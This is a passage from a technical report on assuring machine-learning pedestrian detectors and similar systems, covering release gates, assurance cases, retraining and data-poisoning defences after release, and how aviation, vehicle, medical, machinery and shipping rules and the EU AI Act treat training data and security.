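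Missing evidence or a hash that doesn't match blocks the gate. A combination with too few examples also blocks it, unless the team has explained why the gap is safe and both leads accept the explanation. The leads may let minor problems through, such as an incomplete drive log entry, but each needs an owner and has to be closed before the next gate. Otherwise open problems pile up until the release, when nobody wants to delay the product to fix them.

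What happens after a refusal depends on what the leads found:

| Finding | Where the work returns | What the team repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Too few children on unlit roads | Collection | Labelling, overlap search and counts for the new images |
| Nobody listed people on crutches | Requirements | The safety engineers' review, then collection |
| Annotators disagree about cyclists pushing bicycles | Labelling instructions | Labelling of all affected images |
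| The same street appears in training and verification data | Splitting | The split, and new verification data if developers have seen the images |
| The hash doesn't match | The last approved version | An investigation of every change since |

The crutches case has to go back furthest because it may reveal a new hazard. EASA similarly wants requirements that first emerge during learning to go back to the safety assessment.

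A regulator can take part before any formal application. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) recommended early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid late surprises. It suggests that authorities ask, among other things, how the developer selected, labelled and protected its datasets, which the developer would already have answered at this gate.

### Fitting gates to rapid iteration

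Machine-learning teams might train dozens of models in a week, and a meeting before each one would stop the work. Most of these models don't need a gate because they will never be used in a car. The team can, and often should, experiment freely, even on unapproved data. Early experiments help the team identify the conditions in which the detector performs poorly, and therefore what to include in the data requirements. EASA also expects a team to repeat training until the model performs as required, and to refine the operating domain along the way.

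The gates apply to a controlled development process, separate from experimentation. If the team tries 200 models in a month and wants to use one, it trains that design again on the approved dataset, with recorded code and settings. Only a model from such a run can go to the independent testers. The signatures in the release chain enforce this, because the car rejects any model without a valid training record.

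The gate before independent testing should be the hardest to pass, because developers may learn enough from a failed test to spoil the verification data. Replacing that data for all 240 combinations of conditions would take another 71,760 encounters with pedestrians. Developers should therefore use up their own test data first, and go to the independent testers only when they expect to pass.

Automation makes frequent checks practical. EASA describes automated pipelines that process data, build models and test them, but says that developers can't fully automate steps such as labelling.

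| Software can do it | Software can help | People have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hashes and signatures | Find near-copies of images | Whether the list of conditions is good enough |
| Count examples per condition | Select labels for checking | Whether a gap in the data is safe |
| Repeat a training run and compare the models | Flag unusual images | Whether an attack is realistic |
| Compare the trained model with its converted version | Collect evidence for the assurance case | Whether the evidence supports the claim |

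The software can run its checks after every change, so the people at the gate only need to discuss what requires judgement. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes summarising the results in an "Assurance Profile", similar to a nutrition label. Such a summary is convenient for a low-risk system, but reviewers of a critical system could be tempted to rely on it without examining the evidence.

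An automated check can also fail without anyone noticing, for instance if a script reports success when it can't find the files. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should be qualified if people rely on the output unchecked. The same principle makes sense for the scripts at a gate. A simple weekly test is to run them on a dataset with one altered label and confirm that they reject it. Changing the scripts should require two people, because otherwise an attacker could switch the checks off.

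### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Someone who has to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wanted analysts to try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis, because people who search for dangers find more of them. Templates could make the bias worse, since a team can fill in the blanks without considering whether the argument suits its system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing arguments inappropriately can be dangerous.

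The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had been completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people who wrote and approved it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open.

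Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended calling them "risk cases". He said they should be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the system. A strict gate would also have helped, because the Nimrod's safety case had too many open hazards to pass. But a gate depends on the judgment of the people who staff it, and several organisations had already reviewed that safety case.

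Defenders of assurance cases also reply that standards built on a list of objectives have the same problem in a less visible form. Such a standard rests on an argument that meeting the objectives makes the system safe, and usually nobody writes that argument down. Michael Holloway of NASA had to reconstruct it for DO-178C, the current version of aviation's software guideline. An explicit argument can be biased, but a critic can at least point to the step that fails.

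Another reply is to build the doubts into the case. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method in which the team lists reasons why each claim might be false, called defeaters, and has to rule them out. For claim D, one defeater is that someone removed images after the review. Defeaters are also central to Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, *Assurance 2.0*. Looking for defeaters answers much of Leveson's objection, provided that the people who do it did not write the case and have nothing to lose if it fails. Security engineers are good candidates because they already look for ways to break things.

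Neither side has strong experimental evidence. Until someone produces it, a company would be wise to have one person at each gate whose only job is to argue against passing it.

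## Retraining and updates after release

A detector that passed every gate can become less safe even if its software stays the same. Suppose electric scooters become popular two years after release. Their riders stand upright like pedestrians but move much faster, and the training data contain almost none of them. The roads no longer resemble the verification data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other machines with learned control, warns that a safety claim "can lapse without an obvious failure". The possible causes it lists include recalibrated sensors, updated software libraries, new users and newly discovered hazards.

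Other weaknesses are present at release but become apparent only in use. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study in which researchers examined 950 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised through November 2024. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, which may or may not have come from the machine-learning component.

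### The retraining loop

For the pedestrian detector, the work after release could look like this:

| Step | What the team does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Looks for signs that the detector misses more people | Some misses leave no trace |
| Select | Chooses recordings to bring back from the cars | Only doubtful detections come back, so confident mistakes stay out |
| Check | Reviews the source, labels and overlaps of new images | Errors or planted images get through |
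| Retrain | Trains on a new approved version of the dataset | The detector gets worse in older conditions |
| Compare | Tests the old and new versions on the same verification data | A better average hides new failures |
| Approve | Reopens the claims that the change affects | Reviewers rely on evidence about the old version |
| Deploy | Releases the update to a few cars, then to the rest | A bad version reaches every car at once |

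Monitoring is difficult because a car can't report a pedestrian it didn't detect. The team has to use indirect signs, such as a driver braking hard when the detector has reported nothing, or the radar tracking an object that the camera doesn't detect. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends setting limits for such indicators in advance. When an indicator crosses its limit, the team knows to update the safety argument before the risk becomes unreasonable.

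The team can also check a random sample. Suppose the detector normally misses 1% of pedestrians, and annotators search random recordings each month until they have found 1,000 people. They should expect about 10 misses. If the team sets an alarm at 17 misses, it will get a false alarm about once every three years and have a 78% chance of noticing within a month that the miss rate has doubled. But if the rate doubles only on unlit roads, and those account for 5% of the sample, the expected number of misses rises only to 10.5, so dangerous conditions need their own samples.

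Retraining can start when enough new data have arrived, when the data have drifted, or on a fixed schedule. The FDA's guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives these examples. Until the new version is ready, the company may have to restrict the old one, for instance by switching it off where scooters are common.

Frequent updates make it harder to establish how safe each version is, because each new version starts with no record of its own. If 10,000 cars each drive 30 hours a month, a company that updates monthly collects 300,000 hours with each version. Even without a failure, that only supports a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours. With yearly updates, the limit would be 1 in 1.2 million. Running the new version in shadow mode before release adds some hours, but it can't show how drivers react to the new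 version's braking.

### What each change invalidates

In the assurance case, the claim about unlit roads relied on a clean test result, typical test data, unaltered files and a match between the tested model and the one in the car. Different changes break different parts of that argument:

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Scooters appear, and the car stays the same | That the test data are typical | Hashes, and results for the conditions tested |
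| The team adds images and retrains | All test results for the model | Data requirements, verification data |
| The team corrects labels in the verification data | Every score based on those labels | The model and its training record |
| The carmaker fits a different camera | That both datasets match the car, and the test results | The list of hazards, with a review |
| The company allows driving in snow | The hazard analysis, data requirements and coverage | Results for the old conditions, if the model is unchanged |
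| Engineers update a library on the car's computer | Tests on that computer | Dataset checks, tests of the model before conversion |

A baseline makes these effects traceable. The release record already contains the code, settings and seed, along with hashes of the dataset and the model. If each claim in the assurance case lists the items it depends on, software can compare two release records and mark every claim that needs review. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly calls for linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that keep the evidence valid. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds time stamps and automatic links to earlier versions.

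The comparison can't detect drift, because no file changes when scooters appear. It also can't measure how much a change matters. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests a few targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation of the system when core behaviour changes. For a neural network, that distinction is hard to make in advance. Even a small addition, such as five hundred scooter images, may change how the network responds to cyclists, because training adjusts all the parameters together. It is safer to treat every retraining as a change to core behaviour until the tests show otherwise.

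### How service data can corrupt training

Data from customers' cars are valuable because they show real roads, but the company has less control over them than over its own recordings. They can also carry the detector's mistakes into the next version. Suppose the cars record 1,000 people in wheelchairs and the old detector misses 300 of them. If the company uses that detector to draft labels and annotators add only 200 of the missing people, the other 100 enter the training data as background, and the next version learns to overlook people in wheelchairs.

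An attacker can use the same route without breaking into anything. If cars upload recordings whenever the driver brakes hard, someone wearing a chosen pattern can repeatedly get in front of a car and make the driver brake. An attacker who blocks uploads from foggy areas could also keep the team from learning that the detector fails there. The FDA asks manufacturers what prevents people from maliciously adding or deleting data, or from overtraining the model on repeated data.

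A quarantine reduces both risks. New recordings go into a separate store that the training server can't read, and they leave it only after these checks:

- The car's signature is valid, and the time and place are plausible.
- No single car, street or day contributes more than a set share.
- The batch passes the same label checks and search for near-copies as the company's own recordings.
- A second person approves the batch and records why the team needs it.

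The limit per car is easy to apply and makes poisoning the training data harder. Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned images, the same number as in the language-model experiments. Without a limit, one car could upload them all in a day. If the team accepts at most 10 images per car each month, the attacker needs 25 months with one car, or one month with 25 cars.

Reviewers can still accept a well-designed poisoned image, so the team should keep each batch separate within the dataset so that they can remove it later. The team could also compare models trained with and without each new batch, though this is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

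### Comparing the old and new detectors

The fairest comparison runs both versions on the same verification data. Suppose the data contain 10,000 separate encounters with pedestrians, with these illustrative results:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 9,800 | 40 |
| Old version misses | 60 | 100 |

The old version misses 160 people and the new one 140. Only the 100 encounters on which the versions disagree can show which is better. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the split should be close to 50–50. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

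χ² = (60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4.0.

A value this large would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046), just below the usual 5% threshold. Comparing the two totals as if they came from separate tests would give p ≈ 0.24, so using the same data makes the comparison much more sensitive. The evidence is still borderline, because an exact calculation for the same split gives p ≈ 0.057, which is above the threshold. The team should therefore choose its method before it sees the results.

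Even a clear improvement on average wouldn't settle whether to release the new version, because it misses 40 people whom the old one detected. Suppose that 25 of those 40 are children, while only 5 of the 60 people it newly detects are. For children alone, the statistic is (5 − 25)² ÷ 30 ≈ 13.3, with p ≈ 0.0003, so the new detector is clearly worse at detecting children even though it is better overall.

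Safety engineers therefore need to work out what the car would have done in each of the 40 new failures. A failure matters if the pedestrian is a child ten metres ahead, but may not if the pedestrian is far away and the detector finds them half a second later. As with any failure on verification data, the developers should learn only the condition under which the detector failed, in this case children, and should not see the images.

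Some of the 40 failures may have nothing to do with the new data. Retraining on the old data with a different random seed would also fix some cases and break others. Training a few such models shows how many changes to expect from chance alone. This helps the team find the cause of the failures, but failures due to chance are just as dangerous.

### Planned changes to medical devices

In the US, manufacturers of medical devices generally need a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety, and retraining can easily count as one. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer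 can make those changes without a new submission.

A plan has three parts. The FDA's guidance illustrates it with hospital software that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable:

| Part | What it contains | For the hospital alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether software makes them automatically | Retrain on more data to reduce false alarms |
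| Modification protocol | Rules for data, retraining, testing and updates, with pass marks set in advance | False alarms must fall significantly, and detection of unstable patients must stay within a set margin |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | The risk that fewer alarms means more missed patients |

In the FDA's example, a retrained model that meets these criteria can go straight into use. A second retrained model predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission for this model, even though the change seems like an improvement, because the plan didn't include prediction or a way to test it. Departing from a plan generally makes it illegal to sell the device.

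The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparison with the original reveals gradual decline. If each update were allowed to raise the miss rate by 0.2 percentage points over the previous version, five updates could raise it from 1% to 2% and still pass every comparison with the previous version.

If a version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable after a server crash, for example, but a manufacturer could abuse it by repeating a test until the model passes by luck. An auditor should ask for the failed runs as well.

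*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient could appear in both the training and test data. The developers also checked that performance did not fall unacceptably for any subgroup.

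The FDA's current guidance, reissued in August 2025, keeps the three parts. It is a set of recommendations, so manufacturers can propose another approach.

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, and that the researchers could not identify why the others did not. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right and the 794 devices included these 168, only 15 of the other 626 would have had a plan, so the researchers probably selected or counted devices differently.

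One likely reason is that a plan covers only what the manufacturer can foresee. It could allow retraining on more scans from the same type of machine, but probably not a response to a disease that was unknown when the FDA reviewed the plan.

### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

For vehicles, UN Regulation No 156 (2021) requires an authority to audit how the manufacturer manages updates, rather than approve a list of future changes. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, the regulation has applied to all new types of car, van, truck and bus in the EU since July 2024. The closest standard to the regulation is ISO 24089.

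Before each update, the manufacturer has to work out which systems the update affects and whether those systems have type approval, the official permission to sell a design. Regulation 156 also requires the manufacturer to consider whether existing test results still cover the vehicle. The manufacturer then records the update's purpose, the target vehicles, their configuration before and after, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

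An identification number called the RXSWIN links the software to its approval. The X stands for the regulation concerned, which is Regulation 152 for automatic emergency braking. A register lists the software versions covered by each number, with hashes or similar check values. The number has to change when an update leads to a new or extended approval, so an inspector can read it from the car and see which approved software should be running.

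This register is a baseline for the vehicle, but it covers only the finished software. The regulation doesn't require it to include the training data, so a manufacturer could have a complete register and still be unable to say which images it used to train its detector. The rules on restoring an earlier version have a similar gap. After a failed or interrupted wireless update, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. An update that installs correctly but then misses more pedestrians doesn't count as a failed update under these rules. The manufacturer has to decide for itself when such a problem would justify restoring the earlier version. In its guidance, the FDA asks medical manufacturers whether they have criteria for this decision.

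Regulators are still working out how to handle approved software that changes after a car is registered. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for harmonised national laws on such updates. The World Forum that writes UN vehicle rules has since adopted revised requirements for software identification numbers, with no votes against, according to *UN R156*, a page in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations. In May 2026, according to the same database, the forum's working groups were discussing a proposal to add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering. The proposal would let manufacturers apply for separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road.

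The hardest question for a learned component is whether old test results still cover the vehicle after retraining. On a strict reading of the regulation, they never do, because the retrained detector is a different detector. A looser reading would accept the old results if a paired comparison found no important new failures. It is unclear from the text which reading applies, so much depends on the approval authority.

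### Patching a security flaw against repeating the safety evidence

A security team wants to fix a known vulnerability immediately, while a safety team wants to repeat its tests first. Both can cite cases where the wrong decision led to harm or risk, although the best-known cases don't involve machine learning.

In August 2017, the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the US, a year after researchers had publicised flaws in the manufacturer's devices. Someone nearby with the right equipment could have changed a pacemaker's settings, though nobody was known to have been harmed this way. Based on earlier updates, the manufacturer, Abbott, estimated that the update would make 0.003% of devices (about 14 of the 465,000) stop working completely. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update so that staff could respond if it went wrong.

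The security company CrowdStrike made the opposite mistake in July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, too late to prevent the crashes. Sending the update to a small group of customers first would have prevented most of the harm.

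For a pedestrian detector, the delay in fixing a flaw depends on where the flaw is. If it is in the car's wireless software, engineers can patch that software without changing the model. A matching hash confirms that the model file is unchanged, so the team only has to test whether the patch affects timing or communication with the detector.

If the flaw is in the library that runs the network, the team can run the old and patched software on all the verification images and compare the outputs. There are 71,760 encounters of 30 images each, so at 40 milliseconds per image this takes about a day on one chip, or an hour on 24. If every output is identical, the old detection results still apply. If rounding has changed a few detections, the safety engineers review those.

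A flaw in the model itself, such as a backdoor, is much slower to fix because the team has to find the bad data, retrain and test again. In the meantime, the company can switch off the function, restrict where it works, or return to an earlier model. The earlier model needs checking first, because it may have been trained on the same poisoned images. It would also miss the 60 pedestrians that the model could detect only after the update.

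Slow approval can discourage companies from making repairs. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers in the EU to sell devices whose model never changes. A company can avoid some of the delay by agreeing with its regulator in advance on which kinds of patches need only the identical-output test, and by rehearsing that test before an urgent flaw appears.

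## What sector rules require on data and security

A company must agree different things with its regulator depending on where its software will be used. A system that recognises people in camera images, for example, comes under different rules in a car, an aircraft, a surgical robot, a warehouse machine or a ship. In most of these sectors, one document covers data and another covers security. As of December 2026, nearly all the binding rules concern security, while the documents on training data are drafts, guidance or voluntary standards.

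Security rules mostly protect the finished product or the company's computers in general, and few mention training data, so even strong ones don't make up for weak data rules. A company can follow every rule in its sector and still have nobody responsible for detecting whether someone altered its images before training.

### Aviation's data standard leaves out security

Aviation is close to having its own standard for learned components. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee, which is writing ED-324 (ARP6983 in the US). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation to the US aviation regulator, outlines the seventh draft. The draft covers models that learn from labelled examples and stay unchanged in operation, and only up to development assurance level C, the third of five. A company can't use the standard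 for a function that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B.

The presentation lists information security as out of scope, so a company could meet the draft's objectives without doing a threat analysis. In July 2025 the committee approved a subgroup on security, which plans to start with a gap analysis. The first ballot on the main standard had already closed by then, with about 1,800 comments to resolve.

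At the time, the committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. EUROCAE's official page for the committee, *WG-114*, now lists both ED-324 and the security report as drafts with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee next meets on 7 December. Worked use cases and other supporting material should follow in June 2027.

Even if both documents are published on time, only ED-324 will set objectives for developers to meet. The security document is an "assessment" of concerns. The committee's work on data also began with a statement of concerns, in 2021, and the resulting standard is still unfinished more than five years later. Security requirements could take about as long.

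Aviation already has binding security rules. The EU's Part-IS requires organisations to run an information security management system, a documented way of finding and reducing security risks. It has applied to aircraft designers and manufacturers since October 2025. According to Mondaq's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, it has covered airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services since 22 February 2026, and the risks to consider are those that could affect safety. Poisoned training data clearly could, so a company that designs a learned component should include its datasets among the things it assesses. But Part-IS covers organisations of every kind and doesn't specify how to protect a dataset.

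### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply these to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal is therefore not yet binding.

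The proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in operation, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone pilots.

EASA describes its expectations for data in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article for the aviation training industry. Companies would have to define the operational domain and ensure that the training and test data represent it. They would also need to keep the data traceable and the datasets independent of each other, and check the datasets' quality. Models could learn only offline, and each update would go through a documented change process.

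EASA's comments in that article don't mention attackers, but the rules can hardly leave them out, because EASA presents the proposal as a response to the part of the EU AI Act that includes cybersecurity. EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking also list Part-IS among the regulations concerned. An amendment to Part-IS could state that a company's security system must cover its training data, which would close much of the gap.

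Until the rules are final, developers depend on guidance and case-by-case decisions. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no certification process existed for AI-based systems in aviation. One stopgap is a special condition, a set of extra requirements for a product that the ordinary rules don't fit. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* includes a data management framework meant to ensure that datasets are correct, complete and representative.

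### Road vehicles

The main binding security rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, the companion of the regulation on software updates. Under it, an approval authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system and issues a certificate for up to three years. The authority then examines each new vehicle type, including its risk assessment, protections and security test results. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new types since July 2022 and to all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024.

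The management system must cover development, production and the years after sale. Manufacturers must also show how they handle risks from suppliers and service providers, which could include an annotation contractor. Every risk assessment must address the threats listed in an annex, including attacks through the manufacturer's servers, false software updates and compromised parts from suppliers.

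Training data are not on that list. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could reasonably ask how a carmaker protects its training labels. But it could also accept a risk assessment that begins with the finished model. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard most companies use to comply, makes this second reading easier to justify because it leaves external systems such as training servers out of scope.

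ISO/PAS 8800, the main document on data for cars, is voluntary. A carmaker could therefore get a vehicle approved in Europe with thorough security documentation but no written data requirements for its pedestrian detector, unless the authority asks for them when it examines the braking system.

The US has no equivalent of Regulation 155. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's cybersecurity advice is voluntary. A company that sells the same car in Europe and the US will probably meet the European requirements in both, but US rules don't require it to.

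### Medical devices

In the US, security became a legal condition for selling many medical devices in 2023, when section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect. It applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer has to submit:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release
- evidence of processes that keep the device and related systems secure, including the supply of patches
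- a software bill of materials.

The bill of materials covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. A dataset isn't software, so a manufacturer could list every library in a tumour-detecting device and leave out the scans used to train its model.

The FDA finalized its cybersecurity guidance in 2023 and has since revised it. The guidance recommends what evidence manufacturers should submit, such as a threat model and security test results. A manufacturer that doesn't follow these recommendations needs another way to convince the reviewers.

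The most relevant document on data is an FDA draft guidance from January 2025 on devices with AI. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected and labelled the data, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how they kept the test data independent. Unusually, it also has a cybersecurity section, which names data poisoning as a threat and refers to the main security guidance. A reviewer who follows the draft could ask in the same meeting about the quality of the data and who could change them. Even a final version would only make recommendations.

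### Machinery and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, which doesn't explicitly mention cyberattacks, applies to industrial machines until 19 January 2027. The Machinery Regulation then replaces it and requires a machine's control system to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a dangerous situation. The Regulation has no similarly specific requirement for training data.

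Most manufacturers may assess their own machines and declare that they comply, but an independent body has to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a detector that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. On a narrow reading, only a component that keeps learning while in use counts as self-evolving, so most safety components that use machine learning would not need independent assessment.

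ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification on AI in functional safety, could fill part of the gap. The British standards body BSI describes three uses that it covers. In a warehouse, these could be:

- a learned detector that stops a robot when a person comes close
- a conventional light barrier that stops a robot controlled by AI
- an AI tool that helps engineers design or check either of these.

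The National Academies expect it to become a foundation for standards on machinery, cars and industrial processes. DIN says the first part, which contains the requirements, is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace them. Its development is well behind the technology. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, on 11 April 2026, and the draft must still pass another ballot before publication.

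The scope covers security only through "general considerations" on how threats can affect the safety of an AI system. A robot maker would learn from these that a poisoned detector is a safety problem, but would need another standard for guidance on how to address it.

### Shipping

Ships depend more on classification societies than on government inspectors. These societies are private organisations that set technical rules and check ships against them. Their rules are binding in practice because shipowners need a society's certificate to get insurance and international law requires ships to meet such rules.

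The societies' international association has two common requirements on cybersecurity, E26 for whole ships and E27 for onboard equipment. They apply to ships contracted for construction in July 2024 or later. Each society writes them into its own rules.

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a guidance note from one of the largest classification societies, covers machine learning systems from data collection to maintenance and advises on the documents to submit for assessment. For cybersecurity, it refers readers to the society's separate rulebook, NR659. The guidance note's definition of data quality includes properties such as accuracy, completeness and relevance but, like AMLAS, leaves out integrity.

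The note also excludes the integration of learned systems into larger ones. This seriously limits its value for safety, because a detector that spots small boats affects safety only as part of a system that warns the crew or steers the ship.

### The five sectors side by side

The table covers the EU, except for medical devices, where it covers the US, and shipping, where the rules are international.

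| Sector | Data | Security | Do they refer to each other? | When the authority looks | Binding in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ED-324 (draft), EASA's concept paper | Part-IS | ED-324 excludes security, while the concept paper covers both | From early in development | Part-IS |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | UN Regulation 155, ISO/SAE 21434 | Regulation 155 doesn't list training data as a target | Audit of the company, then a check of each type before sale | Regulation 155 |
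| Medical devices | FDA draft on devices with AI | Section 524B, FDA cybersecurity guidance | The draft refers to the guidance | At the application, or earlier if the manufacturer asks | Section 524B |
| Machinery | ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | Machinery Regulation | TS 22440 treats security in general terms | Often not before sale | Machinery Directive, until January 2027 |
| Shipping | Bureau Veritas guidance note | E26 and E27, NR659 | The note leaves security to NR659 | Approval of plans, then inspections during construction | Class rules on security |

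The timing of an authority's first review matters as much as the file's content. If the product is already finished, the authority can only accept the dataset or make the company start over, which is expensive.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a general AI law that puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Two of its articles together cover most of what the sector documents treat separately.

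Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. The provider has to manage how it collects, labels and cleans data, look for biases and gaps, and consider where and under what conditions the system will be used. For the pedestrian detector, the provider would have to find and fix gaps such as German images without British signs, or a dataset without girls.

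Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and to make the system resilient to errors and attempts to manipulate it. Where appropriate, the provider must also protect against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to fool the model. The article is one of very few binding texts in any sector that name these attacks.

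Neither article sets numerical thresholds, such as how many examples of children at night are enough or how difficult the labels must be to attack. But the same provider has to meet both articles before selling a system, so an assessor could trace how a single dataset was collected and then protected.

### Why cars and aircraft are mostly exempt

Articles 10 and 15 don't apply directly to cars or aircraft. The Act lists existing product laws in two groups, Section A and Section B. High-risk AI in products covered by Section A, such as medical devices, has to meet the Act's requirements. Only a few provisions apply to products covered by Section B, which include cars, aircraft and marine equipment, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The most important of these provisions amend the sector laws. Under Article 108, for example, the Commission must take the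 high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components under aviation law. NPA 2025-07 is a step in that process.

A carmaker that uses a bad pedestrian dataset therefore doesn't violate Article 10, and the sector rule it could violate hasn't been written yet. This arrangement makes sense for industries with experienced safety regulators, because a second approval could contradict the first. But it also means that binding data rules will come last for some of the most dangerous products.

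In July 2026 a new regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B as well. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes the stated reason, that a sectoral approach would simplify the rules for machines with AI. In principle, manufacturers no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

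| High-risk AI | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product in Section A | Software that finds tumours in scans | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Part of a product in Section B | A car's pedestrian detector | None | None, because sector rules apply |

Medical devices may also leave Section A, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a wider reform of medical device law. If that happens, few of the products discussed here will have to meet Articles 10 and 15 directly.

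Systems on the market before these dates must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change. A manufacturer that treats every retrained model as the same design could remain exempt for years.

### European standards that aren't ready

The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the supporting standards were late. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing them. When a company follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means and defend its interpretation.

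Like the sectors, the committee treats data and security separately, with one draft on the quality and governance of datasets and another on cybersecurity. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to speed up the main standards, aiming for the end of 2026. The following May, with harmonised standards still pending, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards and to follow the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

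The Commission originally wanted the start date of the high-risk requirements to depend on whether the standards were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text sets fixed dates instead. Fixed dates help companies plan, but leave them with the risk that the standards are delayed further. If the standards are still missing in August 2028, the makers of tumour-detection software will have to comply without them.

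### Should one standard cover both?

There are good reasons to keep data and security standards separate. People who know how to measure annotator agreement rarely know how to protect a signing key. A single committee would need both kinds of expert, and each group would vote on matters it didn't understand.

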